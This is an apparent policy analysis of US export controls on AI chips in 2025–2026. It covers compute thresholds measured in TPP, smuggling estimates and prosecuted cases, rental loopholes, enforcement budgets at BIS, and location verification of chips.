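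When a Chinese partner uses a shared machine, it is unclear whether the limit applies to peak or average use. Scientists typically submit jobs to a queue, and a job may occupy a large part of the machine for a short time. Suppose the partner runs a one-hour job each week on 1,000 H100s. The centre supplies 15.8 million TPP at its peak, which is over the limit, but its average over the week is about 94,000, less than 1% of the limit. Centres with Chinese partners have until 19 January 2027 to ask BIS which figure counts. If BIS decides that the peak counts, centres already over the limit will need a licence by 17 February to continue.

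## Whether a fixed number keeps its meaning as chips improve

A limit in TPP works only while most purchases below it are harmless and most purchases above it are worth an official's review. Either condition can fail even if the limit doesn't change. Developers learn to train equally good models with less computation, so a fixed quantity of chips becomes more dangerous. The leading companies also build much larger clusters every year, so the same quantity falls further behind what they use. Thresholds should therefore fall over time if the concern is what a model can do, but rise if the aim is to keep other countries a generation behind.

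BIS had both aims in 2025, but it scheduled increases only for validated companies.

### The thresholds in H100s and GB300s

The last column of the table shows how many operations the chips could perform in 90 days of training if they were H100s working with 16-bit numbers at 40% of their top speed. The GB300 figures count single processors, each with a TPP of 60,000.

| Threshold | TPP | H100-equivalents | GB300s | Operations in 90 days |
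|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before one shipment (2025) | 3.2 million | 202 | 53 | 6 × 10²³ |
| Computing power for Chinese customers (November 2026) | 12 million | 758 | 200 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Small-order allowance for a year (2025) | 26.9 million | 1,699 | 448 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Top of the simplest review (draft of March 2026) | 60 million | 3,790 | 1,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Country cap (2025 to 2027) | 790 million | 49,900 | 13,200 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
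| Validated company in one country (2027) | 5.064 billion | 320,000 | 84,400 | 9.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Government commitments (draft of March 2026) | 12 billion | 758,000 | 200,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |

When BIS set the threshold for its shipment notice at 3.2 million TPP, that was equivalent to 25 servers with eight H100s each. Nvidia's standard GB300 rack holds 72 processors and has a TPP of 4.3 million, so a university ordering one rack would have triggered the notice, and the university's whole allowance for the year would have covered six.

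The lowest step of the March 2026 draft, at 60 million TPP, was more than twice the small-order allowance of 14 months earlier. Better chips explain most of that increase. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years, which comes to about 76% in 14 months. Then in November BIS set a lower threshold, 12 million TPP, for its remote-access rule. The three numbers apply to different things, so they need not match, but there is no sign in them that officials were following a formula.

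### Fewer chips, the same computing power

CSIS made the best-known criticism of the fixed country cap, calculating that the 50,000 H100s allowed to each middle-group country would be equivalent to 21,987 of Nvidia's B200s, 13,192 GB300s, or about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. The yearly allowance of 1,700 H100s would be equivalent to fewer than 500 GB300s, and the 320,000 H100s allowed to a validated company in 2027 to 84,400 GB300s.

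The 2027 figure, projected from an estimate that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, has held up fairly well. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its next processor, Rubin, would perform 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second in training. That implies a TPP of 140,000, so the cap would allow about 5,600 of them.

CSIS called this the "shrinking reality" of the caps, which is a little misleading because a country with 13,192 GB300s has the same TPP as one with 50,000 H100s and pays less for both chips and electricity. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that chip release prices double about every five years, so at the rates they report, the price of a given amount of 16-bit speed halves roughly every two years. Filling the small-order allowance cost about $40 million in 2025 and should cost about $20 million in 2027.

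The fall in the number of chips matters to anyone who has already built a data centre. According to CSIS, nearly half of Malaysia's planned data centre capacity for 2027 was designed for Nvidia's newest chips, in racks drawing up to 130 kilowatts. At 72 processors to a rack, the entire country cap would fill 183 racks and use about 24 megawatts, whereas Malaysia was planning roughly 1,700 megawatts of such space. American cloud companies and validated operators could have filled some of the rest with chips that didn't count towards the cap, but a local operator without special status would have had a lot of empty space.

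A limit stated as a number of chips has the opposite fault. If a law exempted any purchase of up to 1,000 AI chips without naming a model, the computing power exempted would more than double every two years with no further decision by government. The March 2026 draft avoided this by naming the GB300, so its thresholds are in effect TPP limits.

### What a buyer under each threshold could train

Bureau of Industry and Security officials described the small-order allowance as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". This is still true. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. A buyer with 1,699 H100s would need more than 20 years to perform that many. Leading developers seldom publish such figures for their newest models, which have probably used more.

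The allowance looks much larger when compared with models that are very good but not the most advanced. CSIS estimated that GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, the leading models of 2023 and early 2024, each took around 10²⁵ operations to train. The same 1,699 H100s could perform that many in less than six months.

DeepSeek's V3 is a harder case for BIS because it came out three weeks before the rule and was then one of the strongest open models in the world. DeepSeek trained it in under two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s but slower connections between chips. A buyer using one year's small-order allowance could have done the same work in about ten weeks. A buyer with 757 H100s, just under the November 2026 limit for Chinese customers, would need five months.

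These times cover only the final training run. DeepSeek also used computing power on research and failed experiments, and a less skilled team would waste more. Even so, the allowance was always enough for a buyer to train a strong model, though not one of the strongest.

The country cap had the same ambiguity on a larger scale. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the cap would let buyers "develop any AI models short of the frontier". A company that obtained a country's whole allowance of 50,000 H100s could have performed 10²⁶ operations, the threshold BIS used to decide which model weights needed a licence, in about two months. Training Grok 4 on those chips would have taken almost ten months. A validated company with 320,000 H100s could have trained it in about six weeks, if BIS had permitted the run.

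### Better training methods

Training efficiency has improved faster than chips have. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, which would reduce it to a ninth in two years. Training a model as capable as V3 would then take about nine weeks on 202 H100s, the level at which the 2025 rule required only a notice from the seller.

The two-thirds figure is rough, because the rate is hard to measure and differs between abilities, and some of the savings appear only at large scale. Even if the compute requirement fell by only half each year, a threshold would have to fall by three-quarters in two years to keep out the same models.

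BIS wanted a delay mainly to give governments and developers time to study each generation of models. By the end of 2026 they will have had two years with V3 and its successors, and anyone can already download V3. By that reasoning, a model becomes less of a concern as it ages, so a threshold can stay where it is or even rise. The reasoning fails for dangers that society doesn't learn to handle. If a future model could guide a novice through building a biological weapon, a two-year delay would help only if somebody used the time to make the weapon harder to build or easier to survive.

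### Would validated companies really have been 12 months behind?

The early part of BIS's schedule for validated companies can now be checked. With a one-year lag, the ceilings imply that BIS expected the most advanced models to need about 120,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 and 220,000 in the third quarter.

The largest cluster was ahead of both figures. xAI's Colossus had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s by March 2025. In July 2025, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said it had 230,000 processors, including 30,000 GB200s. That is about 275,000 H100-equivalents. A validated company's ceiling would have passed the March figure in July 2026 and come close to the July figure in October 2026, so the actual lag was 15 or 16 months.

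The problem would have got worse. If the largest company machines kept growing 2.7-fold a year, the largest would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by December 2026. Musk's plans suggest a machine at least that large, since the first batch of chips for xAI's second site was to be 550,000 GB200s and GB300s, or at least 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The validated company would have been allowed 270,000, but would have needed about 400,000 to stay a year behind a machine with 1.1 million.

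BIS had planned for the same growth during 2026, when the ceiling was to rise 2.7-fold, from 100,000 to 270,000. But it allowed only one small increase for 2027, to 320,000. If the largest machines kept to their trend, they passed 320,000 around September 2025, so a validated company would have been more than two years behind them by the end of 2027.

BIS's estimate may have been more accurate than these figures suggest, because it was for the cluster needed to train a leading model, not the largest cluster anyone would build. Companies also use their biggest sites to run models and test ideas, so not every chip in Colossus was used to train Grok. This mixed use also makes a lag harder to enforce, because outsiders can estimate how many chips a site has much more easily than how many a developer used for one model.

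### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip can multiply and add. How fast a chip runs a model often depends more on how quickly it can fetch the model's weights from memory, because it has to read them again for every word fragment it produces.

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, and every quantity limit in the 2025 rule counted them as equal, but the H200 can generate text faster and hold more conversations at once. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes, and the chip must read all of it to produce each word fragment for a single user. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second from memory, so it can produce at most 48 fragments a second for that user. An H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 68. Each conversation also needs its own working memory. After loading the model, the H100 has 10 gigabytes left for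 this and the H200 has 71, so the H200 can hold about seven times as many conversations.

Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China, shows how much the two measures can differ. Its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's, but its memory is faster. It fell outside the category of chips that the 2025 rule counted, so a buyer in Warsaw could have ordered any number without using any of its allowance. When the US government restricted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the restriction also covered other chips matching the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed.

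In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule for sales to China that limits each chip's memory bandwidth as well as its TPP. BIS has never added up memory across an order, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would count a cluster's total memory as well as its speed.

Chip speed also grows much faster than chip memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory size and bandwidth double only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. In that time 16-bit speed grows about fivefold, so the newest chips provide less than half as much memory for a fixed amount of TPP as before. A TPP limit therefore becomes stricter for buyers who want to run large models, unless they look for chips with unusually good memory, as a well-informed buyer would.

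#### Number formats

Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise a popular measure of Nvidia's progress for comparing 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement. TPP avoids most of this distortion only as long as halving the bit length at most doubles a chip's speed.

A GB300 runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 5,000 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, for a score of 40,000, and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, for a score of 60,000. The law uses the higher score. A laboratory that trains in 8 or 16 bits gets the work of about 2.5 H100s from each GB300, but each one counts as 3.8 under the rule. For such a buyer, the small-order allowance of 448 GB300s was equivalent to about 1,130 H100s, and every figure in the last column of the table above is a third lower if the chips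 are GB300s.

By contrast, a developer who can train well with 4-bit numbers gets more operations for the same TPP than one who needs longer numbers. For example, 448 GB300s at 4 bits perform twice as many operations per second as 1,699 H100s at 8 bits. Improvements in low-precision training therefore loosen a TPP limit, but only for developers who know how to use them.

Scientists who need high-precision numbers would lose the most under a fixed TPP allowance, because more of it would go to 16-bit speed they can't use. Weather and physics models often use 64 bits, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that Nvidia has given 64-bit circuits a lower priority. The speed of these circuits has doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on the type of chip. At the slower rate, 16-bit speed grows more than sixfold in the time 64-bit speed doubles, so the same allowance would end up buying a third as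 much 64-bit calculation.

#### Networks, reinforcement learning and the use of finished models

A TPP total is the same whether 1,699 chips share one fast network or sit in ten separate offices. The network matters greatly for initial training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, because the chips must constantly exchange their results.

Developers now put much of their effort into training after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is much like running a finished model, and many servers can do it in parallel with modest connections between them. As this work grows, TPP's omission of networking matters less and its omission of memory matters more.

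Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on initial training would become less effective as developers turned to models that reason at length before answering. The evidence was mixed at the time. Several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large training runs, and some researchers expected good text to run out, while others disagreed. Caputo's main example was the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. A company could stay under that threshold and then get better answers by letting the model reason for longer.

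Purchase limits hold up better than training limits here, since an H100 counts towards them whatever it is used for. But BIS based its quantities on the size of training clusters, and a stock of chips too small to train a frontier model can still run many copies of one. The small-order allowance came to 212 servers of eight H100s, which could run hundreds or thousands of copies of a very capable model on the same problem if the buyer got its weights by download or theft. BIS did not publish an estimate of how many copies would be too many.

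### Four ways to update a threshold

The Export Control Reform Act asks for two things that pull against each other. The Bureau of Industry and Security quotes it as requiring rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" and have "the flexibility to be adapted". How much flexibility a threshold needs depends on its purpose, as the small-order allowance shows. These are the figures it would have reached if BIS had tied it to different trends, in millions of TPP:

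| What the allowance follows | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as in the rule | 26.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| The speed of new chips (up 62% a year) | 26.9 | 44 | 71 |
| The largest company clusters (up 2.7-fold a year) | 26.9 | 73 | 196 |
| The computation needed for a given ability (down two-thirds a year) | 26.9 | 9 | 3 |

By 2027 the highest figure is 65 times the lowest. Officials can't resolve that difference with better measurements, because the rows are answers to different questions. Someone first has to decide whether the allowance is meant to spare small buyers paperwork, preserve a lead, or keep a certain capability from unknown parties.

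**Scheduled increases** are the easiest for buyers to plan around. Under the 2025 rule, a company knew its ceiling for every quarter until the end of 2027, so it could order electrical transformers and sign leases to match. The government bears the risk of a bad forecast, and the forecast for 2027 already looks poor. Lowering a published figure later would hurt the companies that had relied on it.

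An annual review lets officials correct such mistakes, and BIS promised one for the years after 2027. But a data centre takes longer than a year to plan and build, so a company has to commit money before it knows how many chips it may install. Reviews also run late and attract lobbying.

The United States has already had to raise a fixed computing threshold as chips improved. In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for purchases of powerful computers. Civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, India and Russia, needed a licence for any machine above 7,000 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary business computers soon reached that level, and by 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. Congress had meanwhile made the president wait up to six months before raising the level at which exporters had to give notice,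 so for part of that time the rules covered ordinary machines.

The same could happen to the remote-access rule of November 2026. Morrison Foerster describes a single threshold of 12 million TPP and mentions no schedule for changing it. A rack of 72 Rubin processors would have a TPP of about 10 million, so two racks would exceed the threshold. Companies can still ask for a schedule in their comments on the rule.

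Limits set as **shares of supply** adjust automatically as chips improve. BIS has used them twice, in the 25% and 7% limits on where large cloud companies could put their chips and in the rule that sales of a chip model to China may not exceed half of its American sales. A country cap could work the same way, as a fraction of the world's AI computing power. But applying such a limit requires knowing the total. Nvidia knows how many H200s it has sold in America, but a buyer in Shanghai can't tell whether the limit has been reached. A world total would be even harder to establish, because it depends on the private records of many companies and on guesses about Chinese production. A buyer's limit could also fall because a factory in Taiwan produced fewer chips that year.

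**Thresholds tied to the frontier** come closest to what BIS was trying to do. It could have set the ceiling for a validated company at, for example, a third of the largest cluster in operation. Buyers' limits would then depend on a figure controlled by xAI or one of its rivals, which might keep it secret or exaggerate it. Buyers could also build more whenever the leaders did, no matter how dangerous the models had become.

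The EU's AI Act relies less strictly on a fixed number. Its 10²⁵ figure creates only a presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities. Caputo notes that the Commission must keep the criteria up to date. This flexibility suits a law about finished models, because officials can test them. At the time of sale, a chip seller has no model to test and knows only the quantity ordered, the customer and what the customer says about its plans. A purchase threshold therefore needs a definite number on the day of the order, even if officials expect to change it the following year.

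## Split orders, smuggling and rented computing power

A purchase limit is useful only if someone can tell when a buyer has exceeded it. If 30 buyers in one middle-group country had each used the full small-order allowance of 26.9 million TPP in a single year, together they would have imported 807 million TPP, or about 51,000 H100s. That is more than the country cap of 790 million TPP over three years, and none of these chips would have counted towards the cap.

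Thirty hospitals, banks and universities could have done this innocently, and BIS would have had no reason to mind. But 30 shell companies working for one smuggler would have looked much the same on paper. The chips would have cost about $1.2 billion at 2025 prices, which isn't an impossible sum. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the United States blacklisted in November 2026, had reportedly imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by late 2025, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

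### What the safeguards depend on

The binding text of the 2025 rule gave each ultimate parent company one allowance, so a group couldn't gain more by setting up subsidiaries. This works only if the seller can identify the parent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) describes how Megaspeed passed to a newly incorporated Singapore company in November 2023, three weeks after BIS tightened its controls on Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but suppliers shipped it billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence because it was formally Singaporean.

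Ownership can be just as unclear in the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that at least two Nvidia customers in California have Chinese owners. US export controls don't forbid selling AI chips to a Chinese company within the United States, and an import allowance wouldn't count those chips either, because they haven't left the country yet.

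Certificates depend on the buyer telling the truth, though a false one does give prosecutors something to charge. In a case from March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged* alleges that a man ordered 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, for about $170 million on behalf of a Thai company and certified that they weren't going to China. The seller became suspicious when it saw who was copied into the emails, and the chip maker couldn't verify the end user in Thailand. The sale fell through, as did a later one for 500 servers. The checks worked, but they relied on people at the two companies, who were looking at a very large order.

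For orders within the allowance, it was unclear whether a seller had to do anything beyond collecting the certificate. CSIS also described how a buyer that has used up its allowance could get another company to order for it, which the paperwork wouldn't show. The seller would receive a valid certificate from a company below its limit, and sellers usually can't see where the chips go after delivery. The rule banned such transfers within a country, but enforcing the ban depended on somebody noticing them.

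BIS can detect split orders from notices only if it compares them. It can learn little from one notice of a 300-chip shipment to a new company in Kuala Lumpur. Thirty such notices, naming companies that share a director, would strongly suggest a split order, but an official would need to have all 30 and look up the directors to see the connection.

### How many chips reached China

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its model had two routes. Shell companies bought fairly small quantities from resellers, while cloud companies set up as fronts bought in bulk and passed on part of what they received. The researchers based the number of fronts and the size of orders on known cases where they could, and otherwise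 guessed.

A more recent estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing power. Epoch AI reached it from two directions:

- It added up the chips in known cases, reduced the total for allegations that may be wrong, and then raised it for smuggling that nobody has detected. This gave a median of about 530,000.
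- It multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added something for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave about 700,000.

Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling investigators find. Epoch AI's central guess is about a quarter, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from a tenth to four-fifths possible.

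A third estimate, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, is 452,000 H100-equivalents over the same period. The three estimates agree but are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Trade records offer a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares the two countries' customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in Epoch AI's largest case, the gap would be roughly 100,000 chips. Customs records can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but a gap this size is consistent with the other estimates.

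All these figures may soon need revising. Grunewald cites a report in *The Information* that one Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. It isn't clear how many of these chips the known cases already include. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he probably became aware around 2025 that some chips were possibly reaching China, but he gave no total.

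Epoch AI's median estimate of the amount smuggled equals the combined standard caps of 13 middle-group countries. To bring in that much through small-order allowances alone, smugglers would have needed nearly 200 companies, each using its full allowance in both 2024 and 2025. The largest known cases involved only a handful of front companies.

### Few small cases, but many small orders

Epoch AI lists 12 cases from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The table sorts them by whether one buyer's yearly allowance of 1,699 H100s would have covered all the chips in the case.

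| Size of the whole case | Number of cases | H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 H100-equivalents | 2 | 252,000 | 90% |
| Above one yearly allowance, up to 10,000 | 6 | 27,000 | 9% |
| Within one yearly allowance | 4 | 1,700 | Under 1% |

The two largest cases are Megaspeed and a scheme involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. Both went through companies in Southeast Asia that could buy without a US licence at the time. In the Supermicro case, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that one company bought $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, and that most of them went on to China. The Megaspeed figure is weaker because it represents about 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find in an audit, and Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially"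 all of them after visiting more warehouses. Without Megaspeed, the Supermicro case would still account for more than four-fifths of the total.

In one of the smallest cases, a Florida company whose name suggested an estate agent exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). A Texan company, Hao Global, missed the bottom row by only 77 chips.

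On this evidence, large purchases that needed no licence were a much bigger problem than small purchases. But investigators and journalists are more likely to notice a large scheme. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study of trade and procurement records for the research group C4ADS, identified 50 small diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total. The average was $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. Chinese resellers have also told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips. Some of those orders may be parts of a large shipment split up after it reached China, so small sales there don't prove that the chips were bought abroad in small quantities.

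A large case can also consist of small orders. In October 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of EarthMade Computer, a Californian company, over servers worth more than $300 million. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that one of the orders was for 27 servers, at about $7.6 million. At eight chips per server, that order contained 216 chips, an eighth of one yearly allowance. At the same price per server, the whole scheme would have needed about five allowances. Another Californian company, ALX Solutions, made at least 20 shipments in almost three years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). Epoch AI puts the company's total at about 1,600 H100s, so its shipments averaged about 80 chips at most.

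A limit on the size of each order would therefore have missed much of this trade. A limit on each owner's yearly total, which BIS chose, would have caught the large front companies if somebody had kept an accurate count.

Some evidence suggests that smugglers expected the 2025 Diffusion Rule to hinder them. Sellers were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Fortune (2026) quotes messages from the Supermicro indictment in which Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, offers to ship 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips and adds, "Let us run fast before May 13!" Prosecutors also allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May of that year. Liaw may have had another reason to hurry, and the 512 chips, with a total TPP of about 18 million, would have fitted within a single allowance. But a company that had been buying tens of thousands of chips without a licence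 would have had good reason to fear the deadline.

### Why rental weakened limits on purchase

Purchase limits count each chip against its owner. If a Singaporean company without a Chinese parent bought 10,000 H100s and rented all of them to a developer in Hangzhou, as the rules then generally allowed, a count of purchases would show 10,000 chips in Singapore and none owned by Chinese companies. The developer could train the same models on the rented chips as on chips it had bought.

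Nobody has a good count of how much computing power Chinese companies rented this way. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's total. Combined with Epoch AI's figures for smuggled, imported and domestic chips, that implies between 300,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents of rented power. This range is very rough because the two sources cover different dates and either could be very inaccurate.

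Megaspeed bought chips to rent to Alibaba and others, and Nvidia's auditors initially found about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. ByteDance is expected to be leasing 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. If it used all of that for AI chips, it could run about 600,000 H100s at roughly a kilowatt each, about 12 times Malaysia's old country cap.

The November 2026 limit applies to the computing power supplied to Chinese customers, regardless of who bought the chips or when. But customers can split orders here too, because the 12 million TPP limit applies to one data centre or a linked group. A customer renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators would have 7,000 in all, while every operator stayed below the limit. Chips scattered over ten networks are poorly suited to one large training run, but they could still run finished models.

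No operator can see what the other nine supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how Chinese companies use American chips, or get round the controls, without a system for identifying cloud customers. If operators reported those customers to one agency, officials could add up how much computing power each one rents across the market. The November rule has no such notification tier for rentals.

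### The agency that has to count

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, of which about $55 million was for enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three cases reported in the press. It calculated that enforcement funding had fallen in real terms even as BIS took on controls against Russia and on AI chips, and urged Congress to grant the White House's request for $313 million in the 2026 fiscal year, an increase of 64%.

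Licensing was under strain as well. BIS handled about 38,000 applications for all kinds of goods in the 2023 fiscal year and took 38 days on average. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications had stalled amid turmoil at the agency, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. A presumption of approval does little for buyers while their applications wait to be reviewed.

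A free tier reduces this problem by keeping small orders out of the queue. In November 2026 BIS chose not to have a free tier for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, so an order for eight H100s now takes up an official's time, as an order for 8,000 does. The allowance would have replaced that work with keeping a running total for every buyer. Software could do most of the adding if sellers filed certificates in a standard form with a company registration number, but people would still have to find out who is behind each company.

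In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview by Tavenner (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that BIS finds diversion through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' reports of their own violations and inspections abroad. He thinks complete prevention is impossible and that the aim should be to break up the large smuggling rings. A system that catches a company buying 80,000 chips but misses one buying 80 would do fairly well by that standard.

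Inspections can fail even when they take place. The Supermicro indictment alleges that the defendants put out thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and later used some of them to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection.

Sellers' own checks are also limited because each company knows only its own customers. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that other companies that buy from Nvidia kept supplying Megaspeed. CNAS proposed requiring a notice to BIS whenever a controlled chip leaves the country, moves between foreign countries or changes owner. BIS could have used those notices to compare a buyer's certificate with the buyer's actual purchases, which it had no easy way to do under the 2025 rule. The notices would be most useful if they also covered small orders, which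 nobody reviews.

### Checking where a chip is

Officials could also check a chip's location remotely. In the method that researchers favour, which BIS had already suggested to applicants for validated status, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the delay sets a maximum distance, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. Satellite positioning is not a good substitute, because its signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake.

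The hardware for location verification is already in the chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would only have to update the built-in software, and that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy around the world. CSET compared five kinds of check, including video inspections and posting chips back to the maker, and judged that only signal timing and physical inspection were secure and accurate enough. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing.

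On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use its tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is about half a percent of the roughly 20 million AI chips Epoch AI has counted worldwide. Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say what would happen to companies that refuse. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations and so exclude every H100 and H200. Well-resourced adversaries might also be able to fake a chip's location.

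Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte shipped a rack of 72 GB300 processors to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte says the shipment had the required export licence. The rack ended up in Shanghai, and nobody has explained how. Bloomberg traced it about a year later, after its serial number appeared in a Chinese loan filing. The rack would have fitted easily within one buyer's 2025 allowance, but a working location check could have raised the alarm when it first went online in Shanghai or when it stopped responding.

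According to CSET, signal timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell whether 30 companies with chips in Kuala Lumpur have separate offices or share one hall. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between verifying a chip's location, its user and its use. A country cap depends on where the chips are, the small-order allowance on who owns them, and the November 2026 limit on who uses them. Location checks would help a great deal with the cap, somewhat with the allowance, and very little with rental, because rented chips are where they should be.

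They would also weaken one of the main reasons for a cap. BIS wanted to limit how many chips could leak from a country because it couldn't detect the leaks. If it could detect them, it would have less need to ration honest companies in Warsaw because of dishonest ones. Someone who wants caps to keep the largest clusters in the United States, or to hold other countries a generation behind, would have no reason to drop them and would find them easier to enforce.

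rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes giving chip makers more access to foreign markets in return for better security features. BIS could apply this to small orders in Brazil or Thailand by exempting them from licensing only if the chips report their location. A university in São Paulo could then buy 64 chips without waiting for a licence. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* examines whether controls built into chips can replace enforcement by institutions. Here they clearly can't, because if the 64 chips stopped reporting, BIS would still have to send somebody to find out whether they were in China or the university had just unplugged them.
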